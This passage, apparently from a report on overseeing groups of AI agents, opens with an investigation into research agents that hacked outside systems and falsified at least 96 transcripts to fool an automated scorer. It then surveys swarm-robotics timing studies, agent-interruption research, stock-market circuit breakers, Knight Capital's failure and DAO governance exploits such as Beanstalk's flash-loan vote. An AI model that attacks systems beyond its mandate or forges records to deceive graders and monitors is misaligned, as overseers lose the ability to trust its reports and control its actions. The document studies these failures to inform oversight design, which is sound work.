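OpenAI limited the investigators' inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message board and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read do come from those days. They saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the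 investigators state that, apart from the removals they marked, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of words and word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often took on the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

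Agents falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, by making it appear that they had run one command when they had run another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI states that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, so both statements can be true only if graders and monitors use a different record.

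The message board is large but not fully reliable as evidence, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed messages but cannot rule it out. The agents were more candid in their written reasoning, where they described their forgeries and showed little interest in hiding those descriptions. A reviewer who saw only the commands and their results could have missed the deception.

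## Experiments with robot swarms: when waiting before intervening works better

Once OpenAI's agents were attacking other systems, every hour of delay let them do more harm, but robotics researchers in the 2010s studied situations in which delay can help. They worked with *swarms*, groups of simple robots that have no central planner and adjust their movements to the robots nearby. A command takes time to spread through a swarm, and a second command that arrives too soon can scatter the robots. The researchers called the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it settles *neglect benevolence*.

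### What the first experiments measured

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots in a search for 40 targets on a 100-by-100-metre field. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together, so a fragmented swarm was of little use. The operator could stop the robots, send them in a compass direction, or tell them to close up. Each robot started with a random error in its direction and reduced it by averaging its direction with those of its neighbours every two seconds.

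Each operator did the task under three conditions, in random order. One had no communication delay. Another had a delay of 10 seconds each way, so operators saw the effect of a command 20 seconds after giving it. The third had the same delay but added a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
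| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity is zero when a swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the swarm becomes harder to split. The delay led people to give about a third fewer commands, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues took this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

But people also found fewer targets. The delay both made them wait and gave them out-of-date information, and the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. With the predictive display, which restored much of the missing information, people still gave few commands, yet they found no more targets than without a delay. Waiting was clearly associated with a more cohesive swarm, but the experiment did not show that it made the search more successful.

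### Calculating the best moment

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defined the idea formally and devised an algorithm for finding the best time to give a command. When the aim is to reach a new goal quickly, the definition amounts to this:

T(d) = d + R(x(d))

Here d is how long the operator waits, x(d) is the state of the swarm when the wait ends, and R is the time the swarm then needs to reach the new goal. The swarm's current state is neglect benevolent if some wait makes T(d) smaller than T(0), that is, if waiting shortens the travel time by more than the length of the wait.

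A made-up example with one robot shows how that can happen. The robot starts 100 metres from its depot and covers a tenth of the remaining distance each second, so it slows down as it gets closer. The operator now wants it to stop 10 metres short of the depot, give or take a metre.

| When the operator gives the new command | When the robot arrives |
|---|---|
| At once | 45 seconds |
| After 10 seconds | 43 seconds |
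| After 22 seconds | 22 seconds |
| After 30 seconds | 46 seconds |

If the operator sends the command at once, the robot starts slowing down for the nearer goal. If the operator waits, the robot keeps up its speed towards the depot and reaches the new goal on the way. After 30 seconds, it has overshot the goal and has to come back.

Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, describes a whole swarm changing formation in a room. The best time to give the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. If arrival time was the measure, waiting the extra 10.6 seconds must have saved more than 10.6 seconds of movement. In another example, an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, but all of them reached it when the command was delayed.

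Sycara also reports a proof that every stable linear time-invariant system exhibits neglect benevolence. Such a system settles down by itself, responds in proportion to its inputs and follows rules that do not change over time. The single robot above is an example, but whether it benefits from waiting depends on how it is programmed. A robot that drove to the new goal at full speed would gain nothing. The proof covers a large class of machines, but it doesn't establish that groups in general do better when left alone.

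Thome (2014), in a poster also titled *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, demonstrated the effect outside simulation, with wheeled robots that changed formation from a square to a line. Software chose when to intervene.

### Whether people can find that moment

*Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reports that people can learn roughly when to act. Participants had to redirect a swarm from one formation to another, and did better with displays that made the robots' progress towards agreement easier to see. But the participants almost always gave their commands before the best time, according to *Human Interaction Through an Optimal Sequencer to Control Robotic Swarms* (Li, Nam and colleagues).

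Operators may lose some of that impatience with experience. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), operators had ten minutes to gather 25 simulated robots into one group in an arena divided by walls. Most operators could see only what a single robot sensed. When nobody intervened, the largest group at the end contained 42% of the robots.

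| Operators | Average wait before first command | Robots in the largest group, by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 19 untrained people | 5.6 seconds | 45%, 53%, 51% |
| 16 untrained people, first trial with a view of the whole arena | 11.5 seconds | 90% |
| The same 16, later trials without that view | 3.4 seconds | 49%, 59% |
| 3 people with an hour's training | 11.5 seconds | 69%, 65%, 57% |
| 3 experts from the development team | 43.0 seconds | 76%, 80%, 99% |

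The experts' long wait gave the robots time to form small clusters, which are easier to lead than scattered individuals. Kapellmann-Zafra and colleagues see this as evidence that operators learn to use neglect benevolence. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three experts, who knew the system well and also checked the sensors more and moved the robots less. Information seems to have mattered more than patience. People who could see the whole arena waited as long as the trained operators but gathered far more robots. Untrained people without that view did no better than a program issuing random commands.

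An operator who can't calculate the best moment to intervene might still estimate whether a swarm is ready. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) suggests using the time since the last command, how accurately the robots are following their direction, and how well they are holding together.

People may not use software that offers them more help. Li and colleagues gave 11 of their 21 participants a tool for directing ten robots. The participant set how long each behaviour should last, and the tool then chose the sequence of behaviours. The tool produced only about a quarter of these participants' sequences, and their robots' paths were not reliably shorter than those of the other participants' robots. It sometimes took up to eight seconds to respond, and some of its sequences seemed not to account for obvious obstacles.

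An attacker can also use timing to manipulate a swarm. Carnegie Mellon University's summary of Nagavalli's doctoral thesis describes a demonstration in which changing only the timing of some robots' position updates changed where the whole swarm ended up. If software agents reach decisions in a similar way, freezing a few of them during a vote could change the result.

### How many machines one person can supervise

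For robots that work independently, researchers usually assume that performance falls when nobody attends to them. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably alone, and *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to put it right. Together they give the *fan-out*, the number of machines one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a machine can run alone for 10 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. After helping the first machine, the operator has 10 minutes to help the other ten before the first needs help again.

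That schedule has no slack, and Sycara describes fan-out as an upper bound. If all 11 machines need help at once, the last waits ten minutes and the average wait is five. Ordinary variation also causes queues. If the 10 minutes and the 1 minute are averages of exponentially distributed times, a standard assumption in queueing theory, then on average 2.6 of the 11 machines are out of action, and the average wait for help to begin is a little over two minutes. With six machines, the average wait falls to about 40 seconds.

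*Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* applies fan-out to identical robots that work independently. When a person also has to coordinate them, the work grows faster than the number of robots. AI agents can also break the assumption of independence, since eleven copies of one model with the same faulty instruction will probably go wrong together. A single command that freezes all of them is then more useful than a quick operator.

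When robots have to wait for an operator, the order matters. Sycara describes experiments in which people searched for disaster victims while repairing failed robots. They did better with an alarm panel that showed every failure than with software that sent them to one robot at a time, in the order the robots had failed. When repair times differed, doing the shortest repairs first worked about as well as the alarm panel.

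Dealing with the quickest problem first is a poor rule when some failures do much more damage than others. Suppose one agent is losing €1 a minute and takes one minute to stop, while another is losing €100 a minute and takes three. Stopping the €1 agent first costs €401 in total, but stopping the €100 agent first costs €304.

### Correcting a course and stopping harm

Waiting can help an operator redirect a swarm because how long the robots take to carry out a new command depends on where they are when it arrives. An order to switch off their motors works from any position, so delaying it only allows more harmful actions. Communication delay adds to the time before the robots stop. In the delayed condition of Walker and colleagues' experiment, the robots moved at half a metre a second, so they would have travelled ten metres between a mistake and the arrival of a stop command, even if the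 operator had reacted instantly.

Letting a payment already in progress finish can still be sensible, but that is very different from letting the whole group of agents continue. When OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June, they gave the agents more time without any sign that their behaviour would stabilise.

Giving an operator more power over a swarm can also make the operator's mistakes more harmful. Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019), in *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, simulated robots that search for a good site much as honeybees do. They put traps around the best site, and a simulated operator who didn't know about the traps directed robots there. With a weak control that attracted only robots already exploring nearby, the swarm lost at most 21% of its members. With a stronger control that also sent out robots from the base, the swarm lost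 at least 80%.

Weak control protects a swarm from a badly informed operator, but it would be useless in an emergency. A designer could instead give operators limited power to steer and full power to stop. A mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken order to advance, though that depends on what the machines are doing.

### Interrupting language-model agents

The robots in the swarm experiments followed a few fixed rules, but language-model agents can interpret, misunderstand or argue with an instruction. Researchers have only recently begun to study when to interrupt these agents.

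The nearest parallel to a swarm operator who intervenes too early is an AI agent that interrupts another. In *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026), one agent received another's message in pieces and decided after each piece whether to interrupt. With simple prompting, it tended to interrupt before it had enough information, which shortened the current exchange but often led to more rounds of conversation or worse results.

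People interrupt for more varied reasons. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent, half of which they chose themselves. Participants stepped in to correct errors, to add preferences they hadn't mentioned, and to handle pages that the agent couldn't. Some stopped the agent early to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo. Some people rarely intervened, some stepped in late and finished the task themselves, and others made brief corrections earlier and then handed control back.

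The researchers trained models to predict, before each action, whether the person would intervene. Training improved the accuracy of these predictions by 61% to 63%, and people rated agents that used the predictions 36.8% more useful. But the timing score treats whenever a person stepped in as the correct moment. If people tend to act too soon, as they did with swarms, a model trained on their behaviour will learn the same bias. The usefulness ratings also don't measure whether the agents made fewer serious mistakes.

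Experience seems to affect people differently with coding agents than in the swarm experiments. Anthropic's usage data, republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%. Experienced users also more often let it run without approving each action, so they had moved from checking actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. The interruption rate nearly doubled, though The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the rise. The figures don't show whether the interruptions were well timed, and experienced users may have been setting harder tasks.

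How well an interruption works also depends on how the agent responds. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, which tests six language models on long web tasks in which the user sends new instructions partway through. It covers three kinds of interruption and five types of website, and includes runs with several interruptions in a row. Earlier actions leave lasting changes on the sites, so an agent can't just start again.

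None of these studies varied when a person intervened in a group of AI agents, so the case for waiting has to rest on how similar such a group is to a robot swarm. Suppose the café owner moves a delivery from Monday to Tuesday, and the purchasing, dairy and carrier agents start rearranging it. If the owner changes the day again before all three have confirmed, the milk could be ready on one day and the van on another, so it is sensible to wait a minute for the confirmations. If the purchasing agent is instead reordering coffee every few minutes, the owner should freeze it at once.

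The comparison with robot swarms doesn't hold when agents fail to settle. Nobody has proved that a group of language-model agents will reach agreement, and its members may keep arguing or copy one another's mistakes. An owner who decides to wait therefore needs a deadline and a reason to expect the agents to settle by then.

A gate like SoundGate could make waiting safer by holding back payments and bookings while the agents finish coordinating. This would work best when all the agents belong to one company. The café's agents have to message the dairy and the carrier to reach any agreement, so a gate that blocked those messages would prevent them from reaching one.

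## Trading halts and the Knight Capital failure

An owner who lets a group of agents settle has to judge how long to wait. Stock exchanges, which have dealt with automated traders for decades, make much of that judgement in advance. Their *circuit breakers* are rules that stop trading for a set time when prices fall by a set amount, whatever the cause.

### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The US stock and futures regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), traces the crash to an already nervous market and one large automated order. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.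 The E-mini is a future whose price closely follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

Heavier trading therefore made the program sell faster. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts, then traded them back and forth with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

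At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. The regulators concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, testified that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept falling steeply. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and the price might have recovered without the pause. Still, the stock market fared much worse. Many automated traders there had withdrawn at the same moment, each following a private rule for when to stop. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

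The pause worked without a diagnosis, which the regulators took nearly five months to publish. A mistaken pause would also have done very little harm. An advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. CME still uses automatic pauses. CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers* describes one that suspends a future and its linked options when the price moves too far, too fast. Interactive Brokers records several of these suspensions on 9 April 2025, after news of a pause in US tariffs.

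### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had no comparable stop on its order router, the program that sent orders to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the router cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

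The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. An old function called Power Peg had once done this job, with a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old function. In July 2012, new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new software, and nobody checked the work.

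Warnings began at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders and, without the counter, kept sending them. Over about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed large positions building up at the open, but the account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarms, and lagged when trading was heavy.

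Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is a reasonable first guess when a system fails just after an update, but here it meant that the reused setting could switch on only Power Peg, so all eight servers now had the fault. If orders were spread evenly among the servers, the attempted fix would have multiplied the number of mishandled orders by eight.

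Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever had caused the fault. The router carried only about 1% of US share trading, so disconnecting it by mistake would have inconvenienced some customers, while the fault was costing an average of $10 million a minute. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. OpenAI's responders faced a similar problem on 19 July 2026, when they had to trace an alert to a particular test before they knew what to stop.

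Knight also had a $2 million position limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to any automatic control. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. At the average rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second. An automatic block at that point would not have required anyone to diagnose the problem or react. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

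Knight still held the positions after the orders stopped, and its loss came from them. More than 14 months later, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the first case under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets. The fine was under 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm, so it probably added little to Knight's reasons for improving its controls. The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review those controls.

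### How a market-wide halt works

A broker can disconnect only its own systems, but the US exchanges share a rule that halts the whole stock market when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

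The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. The exchanges write these rules and the SEC approves them. The SEC made the current version permanent in March 2022, after a ten-year trial (Federal Register, 2022). The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis of any halt within six months.

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading without anyone having to decide at the time. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advisers from trading firms, describes the sequence. A data system checks the index every second from 9:30 a.m. When the index has fallen 7%, the system sends a message, and each exchange halts the shares it lists. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, this happened four times in ten days and halted trading in more than 9,000 securities each time.

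The one manual step was slower. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff listened to a conference call among the exchanges and halted the related futures by hand. The futures stopped about a minute late, even though the call had opened before the threshold was reached and everyone was expecting the halt. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays over the four days. Those trades stood, whereas the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts.

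An automatic halt depends on accurate measurement. On the morning of 24 August 2015, many shares had not yet opened, so the index used their prices from the previous day. According to SEC findings republished in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, this probably made the fall look smaller than it was. The measured fall did not reach the 7% threshold, and trading continued while shares in some very large companies fell by more than 20%. The index provider later changed its method.

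Exchanges also limit the price of individual shares, under a plan adopted after the Flash Crash. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that the limits form a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the original widths as 5% for large companies and 10% for most others, doubled around the open and close. The exchanges have since cut back the doubling. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Like SoundGate, the band first blocks individual actions and lets everything else continue.

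### Reopening by auction

If trading simply restarted where it had left off, the fastest programs would reach the market first and could set off another fall. Exchanges therefore reopen each share with an auction. They collect buy and sell orders beforehand, and then carry out as many as possible at a single price. Suppose the orders for one share look like this:

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that would trade |
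|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| $50 | 300 | 350 | 300 |
| $52 | 100 | 350 | 100 |

The exchange would reopen at $50, the price at which the most shares would trade. Being a millisecond faster than everyone else has little value in such an auction.

The 15 minutes are a minimum, since the rules set no deadline for reopening and a share resumes trading once its auction produces a price. In March 2020, every share in the S&P 500 had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. CME has since begun reopening its futures five minutes before the stock market, so traders have a price to go by when they enter the auctions.

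An auction restores trading without anyone finding out what caused the fall. This works for a market because the cause is often real bad news, and the halt is meant to give people time to absorb it. An auction would not have solved Knight's problem, because its router would have resumed sending faulty orders at whatever price the auction set.

### Thresholds that went out of date

The exchanges introduced the first market-wide halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index of leading US companies fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. They set the thresholds in points, and a fall of 250 points, then about 12% of the index, would stop trading for an hour. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a much smaller percentage loss, and early in 1997 the exchanges raised the first threshold to 350 points.

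Even that threshold was soon too low. On 27 October 1997, trading halted at 2:36 p.m. after the index had fallen 350 points, which was only about 4.5%. Trading resumed half an hour later, and within 24 minutes the index fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff found that worry about an early closure may have been one of several reasons prices fell so fast.

The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds for trading halts in 1998 and set the first at 10%. The working group attributes the absence of a halt in the Flash Crash to the Dow Jones falling only about 9%. But according to its own table of the rules, even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because it had to happen before 2:30 p.m. and the crash began at 2:32. In 2012 the exchanges lowered the first threshold to 7% and extended the hours in which a fall could trigger a halt.

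The 1998 and 2012 changes each followed an event in which the old rule had worked badly. The operators of an agent collective would face the same problem sooner. A limit of 1,000 messages an hour might be more than enough for 20 agents but far too low for 200, so a per-agent limit would need changing less often.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

The main objection to circuit breakers is that investors can anticipate a halt and sell before it starts. Suppose the index is down 6.5%, and an investor who bought shares with borrowed money may need to sell them soon. A halt at 7% would prevent that sale, so it is safer to sell now. Selling pushes the index closer to 7%, which gives other investors the same reason to sell. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

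*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. Investors in the model are less willing to own shares they may be unable to sell. As a halt approaches, the price has to drop far enough to attract someone who will hold the shares through it. Volatility therefore rises near the threshold, large falls become more likely, and the chance of a halt increases at an accelerating rate. On balance, a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off.

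The researchers then looked for this pattern in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility and trading both increased as the market approached a threshold, and that volatility rose faster the closer the market came. These results fit the model. But volatility tends to rise in falling markets whether or not a halt is near, so it is hard to say how much of the increase comes from fear of the halt.

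In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The rule stopped trading on two of its first four days, and the authorities abolished it. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Chinese share prices were already volatile, so the 5% threshold was easy to reach, and the small gap between the two thresholds gave investors good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. Evidence on behaviour just before a halt is less clear. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, studied Chinese index futures and found that volatility and the chance of a fall stayed stable when a halt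 was near, but sudden price jumps became more likely.

Other studies found no rush to trade before a halt. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* examined 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading became slower and less aggressive as prices neared the threshold, whether or not traders knew where it was. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' own trade association, reports that US traders also held back before the halts of March 2020 and that selling pressure eased afterwards.

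The working group likewise concluded that there was no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argued partly that the index kept falling after each halt, so 7% can't have been a special level. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices fall before they reach the threshold. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. Investors had little time to react to an approaching halt on those mornings, although they had seen the futures plunge overnight. The index slid towards 7% over a couple of hours only on 18 March, so March 2020 offers at most one good test.

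The evidence on what the halts achieved is also mixed. According to *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction and would probably have been fine without the halts. The SEC could not conclude whether the halts had calmed the market, but it saw no sign that they had done harm.

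There is a good theoretical case for halts too. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a plunging market, in which people sell because they expect others to sell, to a bank run. A halt can interrupt that cycle, but it helps much less when investors are selling because companies have lost value.

The length of the halt may explain some of the disagreement. An investor can usually tolerate a short interruption in one share, but being locked out of the whole market until the next day is much more serious, and both China's rule and the American rule of 1997 could cause that. AI agents might respond to similar incentives. In AgentCity, enough individual freezes automatically trigger an emergency stop, so an agent that could see the count rising might hurry its remaining payments through.

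### Halting only the machines

Chen advises regulators to set thresholds wide enough for the market's normal volatility, and to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. The first recommendation is easier to follow, because recognising disorder takes judgement and time, which Knight's staff did not have. A price trigger is crude, but it works without anyone diagnosing the problem, and its mistakes are tolerable if the halt is short.

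South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, triggered only six trading halts before 2026. India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026) reports the sixth halt of that year on 7 July, and The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports the eighth on 29 July. The first threshold is a fall of 8% that lasts for a minute, so a momentary error does not stop trading. UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026) adds that traders can cancel orders during the 20-minute halt but cannot enter new ones, and that a ten-minute auction follows. Eight halts in seven months suggest that 8% is too tight for such a volatile market, though we cannot tell from the number alone whether the halts made the falls worse.

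The Korean exchange also has a milder measure, the *sidecar*, which suspends automated program trading for five minutes while other trading continues. On 7 July, a sidecar stopped program selling at 10:23 a.m. It may have slowed the index's decline but did not end it, and the full halt followed at 1:51 p.m.

After an 8% fall halted trading on 4 March 2026, Thailand's stock exchange asked its members to keep program trading off from the reopening that afternoon until the end of the day, MGR Online (2026) reported in Thai. This allowed people to resume trading before programs did. An operator restarting a frozen agent collective could also let people resume work first, handling urgent payments by hand until someone has checked the agents.

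## Freezes and delayed votes on blockchains

The Thai stock exchange ran its market, so it could ask its members to keep their programs off. A group of agents with many owners may have no such operator. Some blockchains have none either, and their users have had to work out in public how to stop a program and how to change it.

A *blockchain* is a record of payments and programs, of which many independent computers keep matching copies. The programs hold money and run automatically. Often no single company can correct a faulty program, so the users vote on changes as members of a *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO.

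### Why an approved change has to wait

Owning more of a DAO's tokens usually gives someone more votes, which they can lend to a delegate. When a proposal passes, software carries it out exactly as written, so a majority could vote to take everyone else's money. A timelock delays this step so that users who object can withdraw their money first. Tally calls the time they actually have to leave the *exit window*.

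Arbitrum, a network built on top of the larger blockchain Ethereum, has one of the longer procedures. Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* sets these steps for a change to the network's software or to the constitution itself:

| Step | Length |
|---|---|
| Forum discussion (optional) | 7 days |
| Non-binding poll (optional) | 7 days |
| Notice before voting opens | 3 days |
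| Binding vote | At least 14 days |
| Waits after approval, including the time for a message to reach Ethereum | About 18 days |

Users have about 18 days to leave if they dislike the result, but those losing money to a bug may have to wait 49 days for the repair, or 35 if the proposer skips the optional steps.

### Compound: nine days to fix a known fault

Compound is a lending program that pays its users rewards in COMP, its voting token. In September 2021 voters unanimously approved Proposal 62, which changed how Compound distributed the rewards. The new code had a bug that paid some users far too much.

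| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Proposal 62 takes effect, and the first estimate puts $80 million at risk |
| Within hours | A user files Proposal 63, which would switch rewards off for the time being |
| 1 October | About $70 million has gone |
| 3 October | 354,000 COMP, worth over $110 million, have gone, and recipients have returned 117,000 |
| 7 October | Voters approve Proposal 64, a more precise repair |
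| 8 October | Proposal 64 takes effect |

The first estimate comes from The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). The later sums come from CoinMarketCap, which put the total exposure at 490,000 COMP, or about $150 million. The last date comes from Compound's newsletter, *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters*. CoinMarketCap expected a two-day timelock after the vote of 7 October, so one of the last two dates is probably off by one day.

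Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that Compound required votes and a timelock to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code. The same rules delayed a repair, Proposal 64, that passed by 1,037,107 votes to none. They also had not prevented the bug, which went through the full procedure as part of Proposal 62.

Removing the two-day timelock would not have saved most of the money, because 72% of the exposed COMP had been paid out by 3 October, before the voting alone could have finished. Compound needed a way to stop the payments while people debated the repair.

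According to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), Compound had an emergency group of four to six people, chosen by the community, who could pause new deposits, borrowing, transfers and forced sales. Whoever designs a freeze has to guess which part of the system will fail, and Compound's designers had not included reward payments among the functions the group could pause.

The slow procedure had one good effect. Proposal 63 was a blunt fix that would have disrupted other companies' products built on Compound, and 13% of the votes went against it. Proposal 64 let those products keep working and continued rewards for users outside the affected markets.

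### Beanstalk: a day's notice and borrowed votes

After Compound's bug, Tally suggested that DAOs might add a fast track for urgent proposals, with a much shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, had a fast track that let a proposal take effect after 24 hours if it had two-thirds of the votes. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used it to take about $182 million.

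The attacker relied on a *flash loan*, a loan that the borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. If the repayment fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so lenders will advance enormous sums without security. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker bought enough tokens to file a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to the attacker.
2. The attacker waited out the 24 hours.
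3. In one transaction, the attacker borrowed over $1 billion, exchanged it for voting power, approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loan.

The security company Halborn puts the attacker's share of the votes at 79%. The attacker kept about $76 million of the proceeds, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*.

Compound's delay was too long to allow a timely repair, whereas Beanstalk's 24-hour delay left people too little time to review a harmful proposal. Anyone could have read the proposal while it was pending, but it seems nobody recognised the harm in time to stop it. A longer delay would have given them a better chance, though it might still not have been enough, because the proposal had almost no support until the moment it passed.

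The position of the delay mattered as much as its length. Beanstalk's wait came before the vote, and rekt.news' *Beanstalk* blames the lack of any wait between approval and execution. If there had been even a one-day wait at that point, users would have seen that a stranger had just won 79% of the votes, and could have withdrawn their funds. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* also faults the program for counting voting power at the moment of the vote. Arbitrum records how many votes each holder has before voting opens, so tokens borrowed for a single transaction add no votes.

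Outside checks had not closed either gap. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's auditor said the code in use differed from the code it had examined, and that the developers disputed this.

A marketplace where agents vote could have the same weakness. An owner who can start a thousand agents for an hour can outvote everyone else as easily as a borrower with a billion dollars can. Locking the list of voters before anyone publishes a proposal would help, and so would a minimum age for voting agents.

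Beanstalk's emergency procedure was also far too broad, because it could carry out any change, including a payment to the person who proposed it. If it had only been able to pause the program, the attacker could have interrupted the program but not taken any money.

### Sui: a freeze first, then a vote

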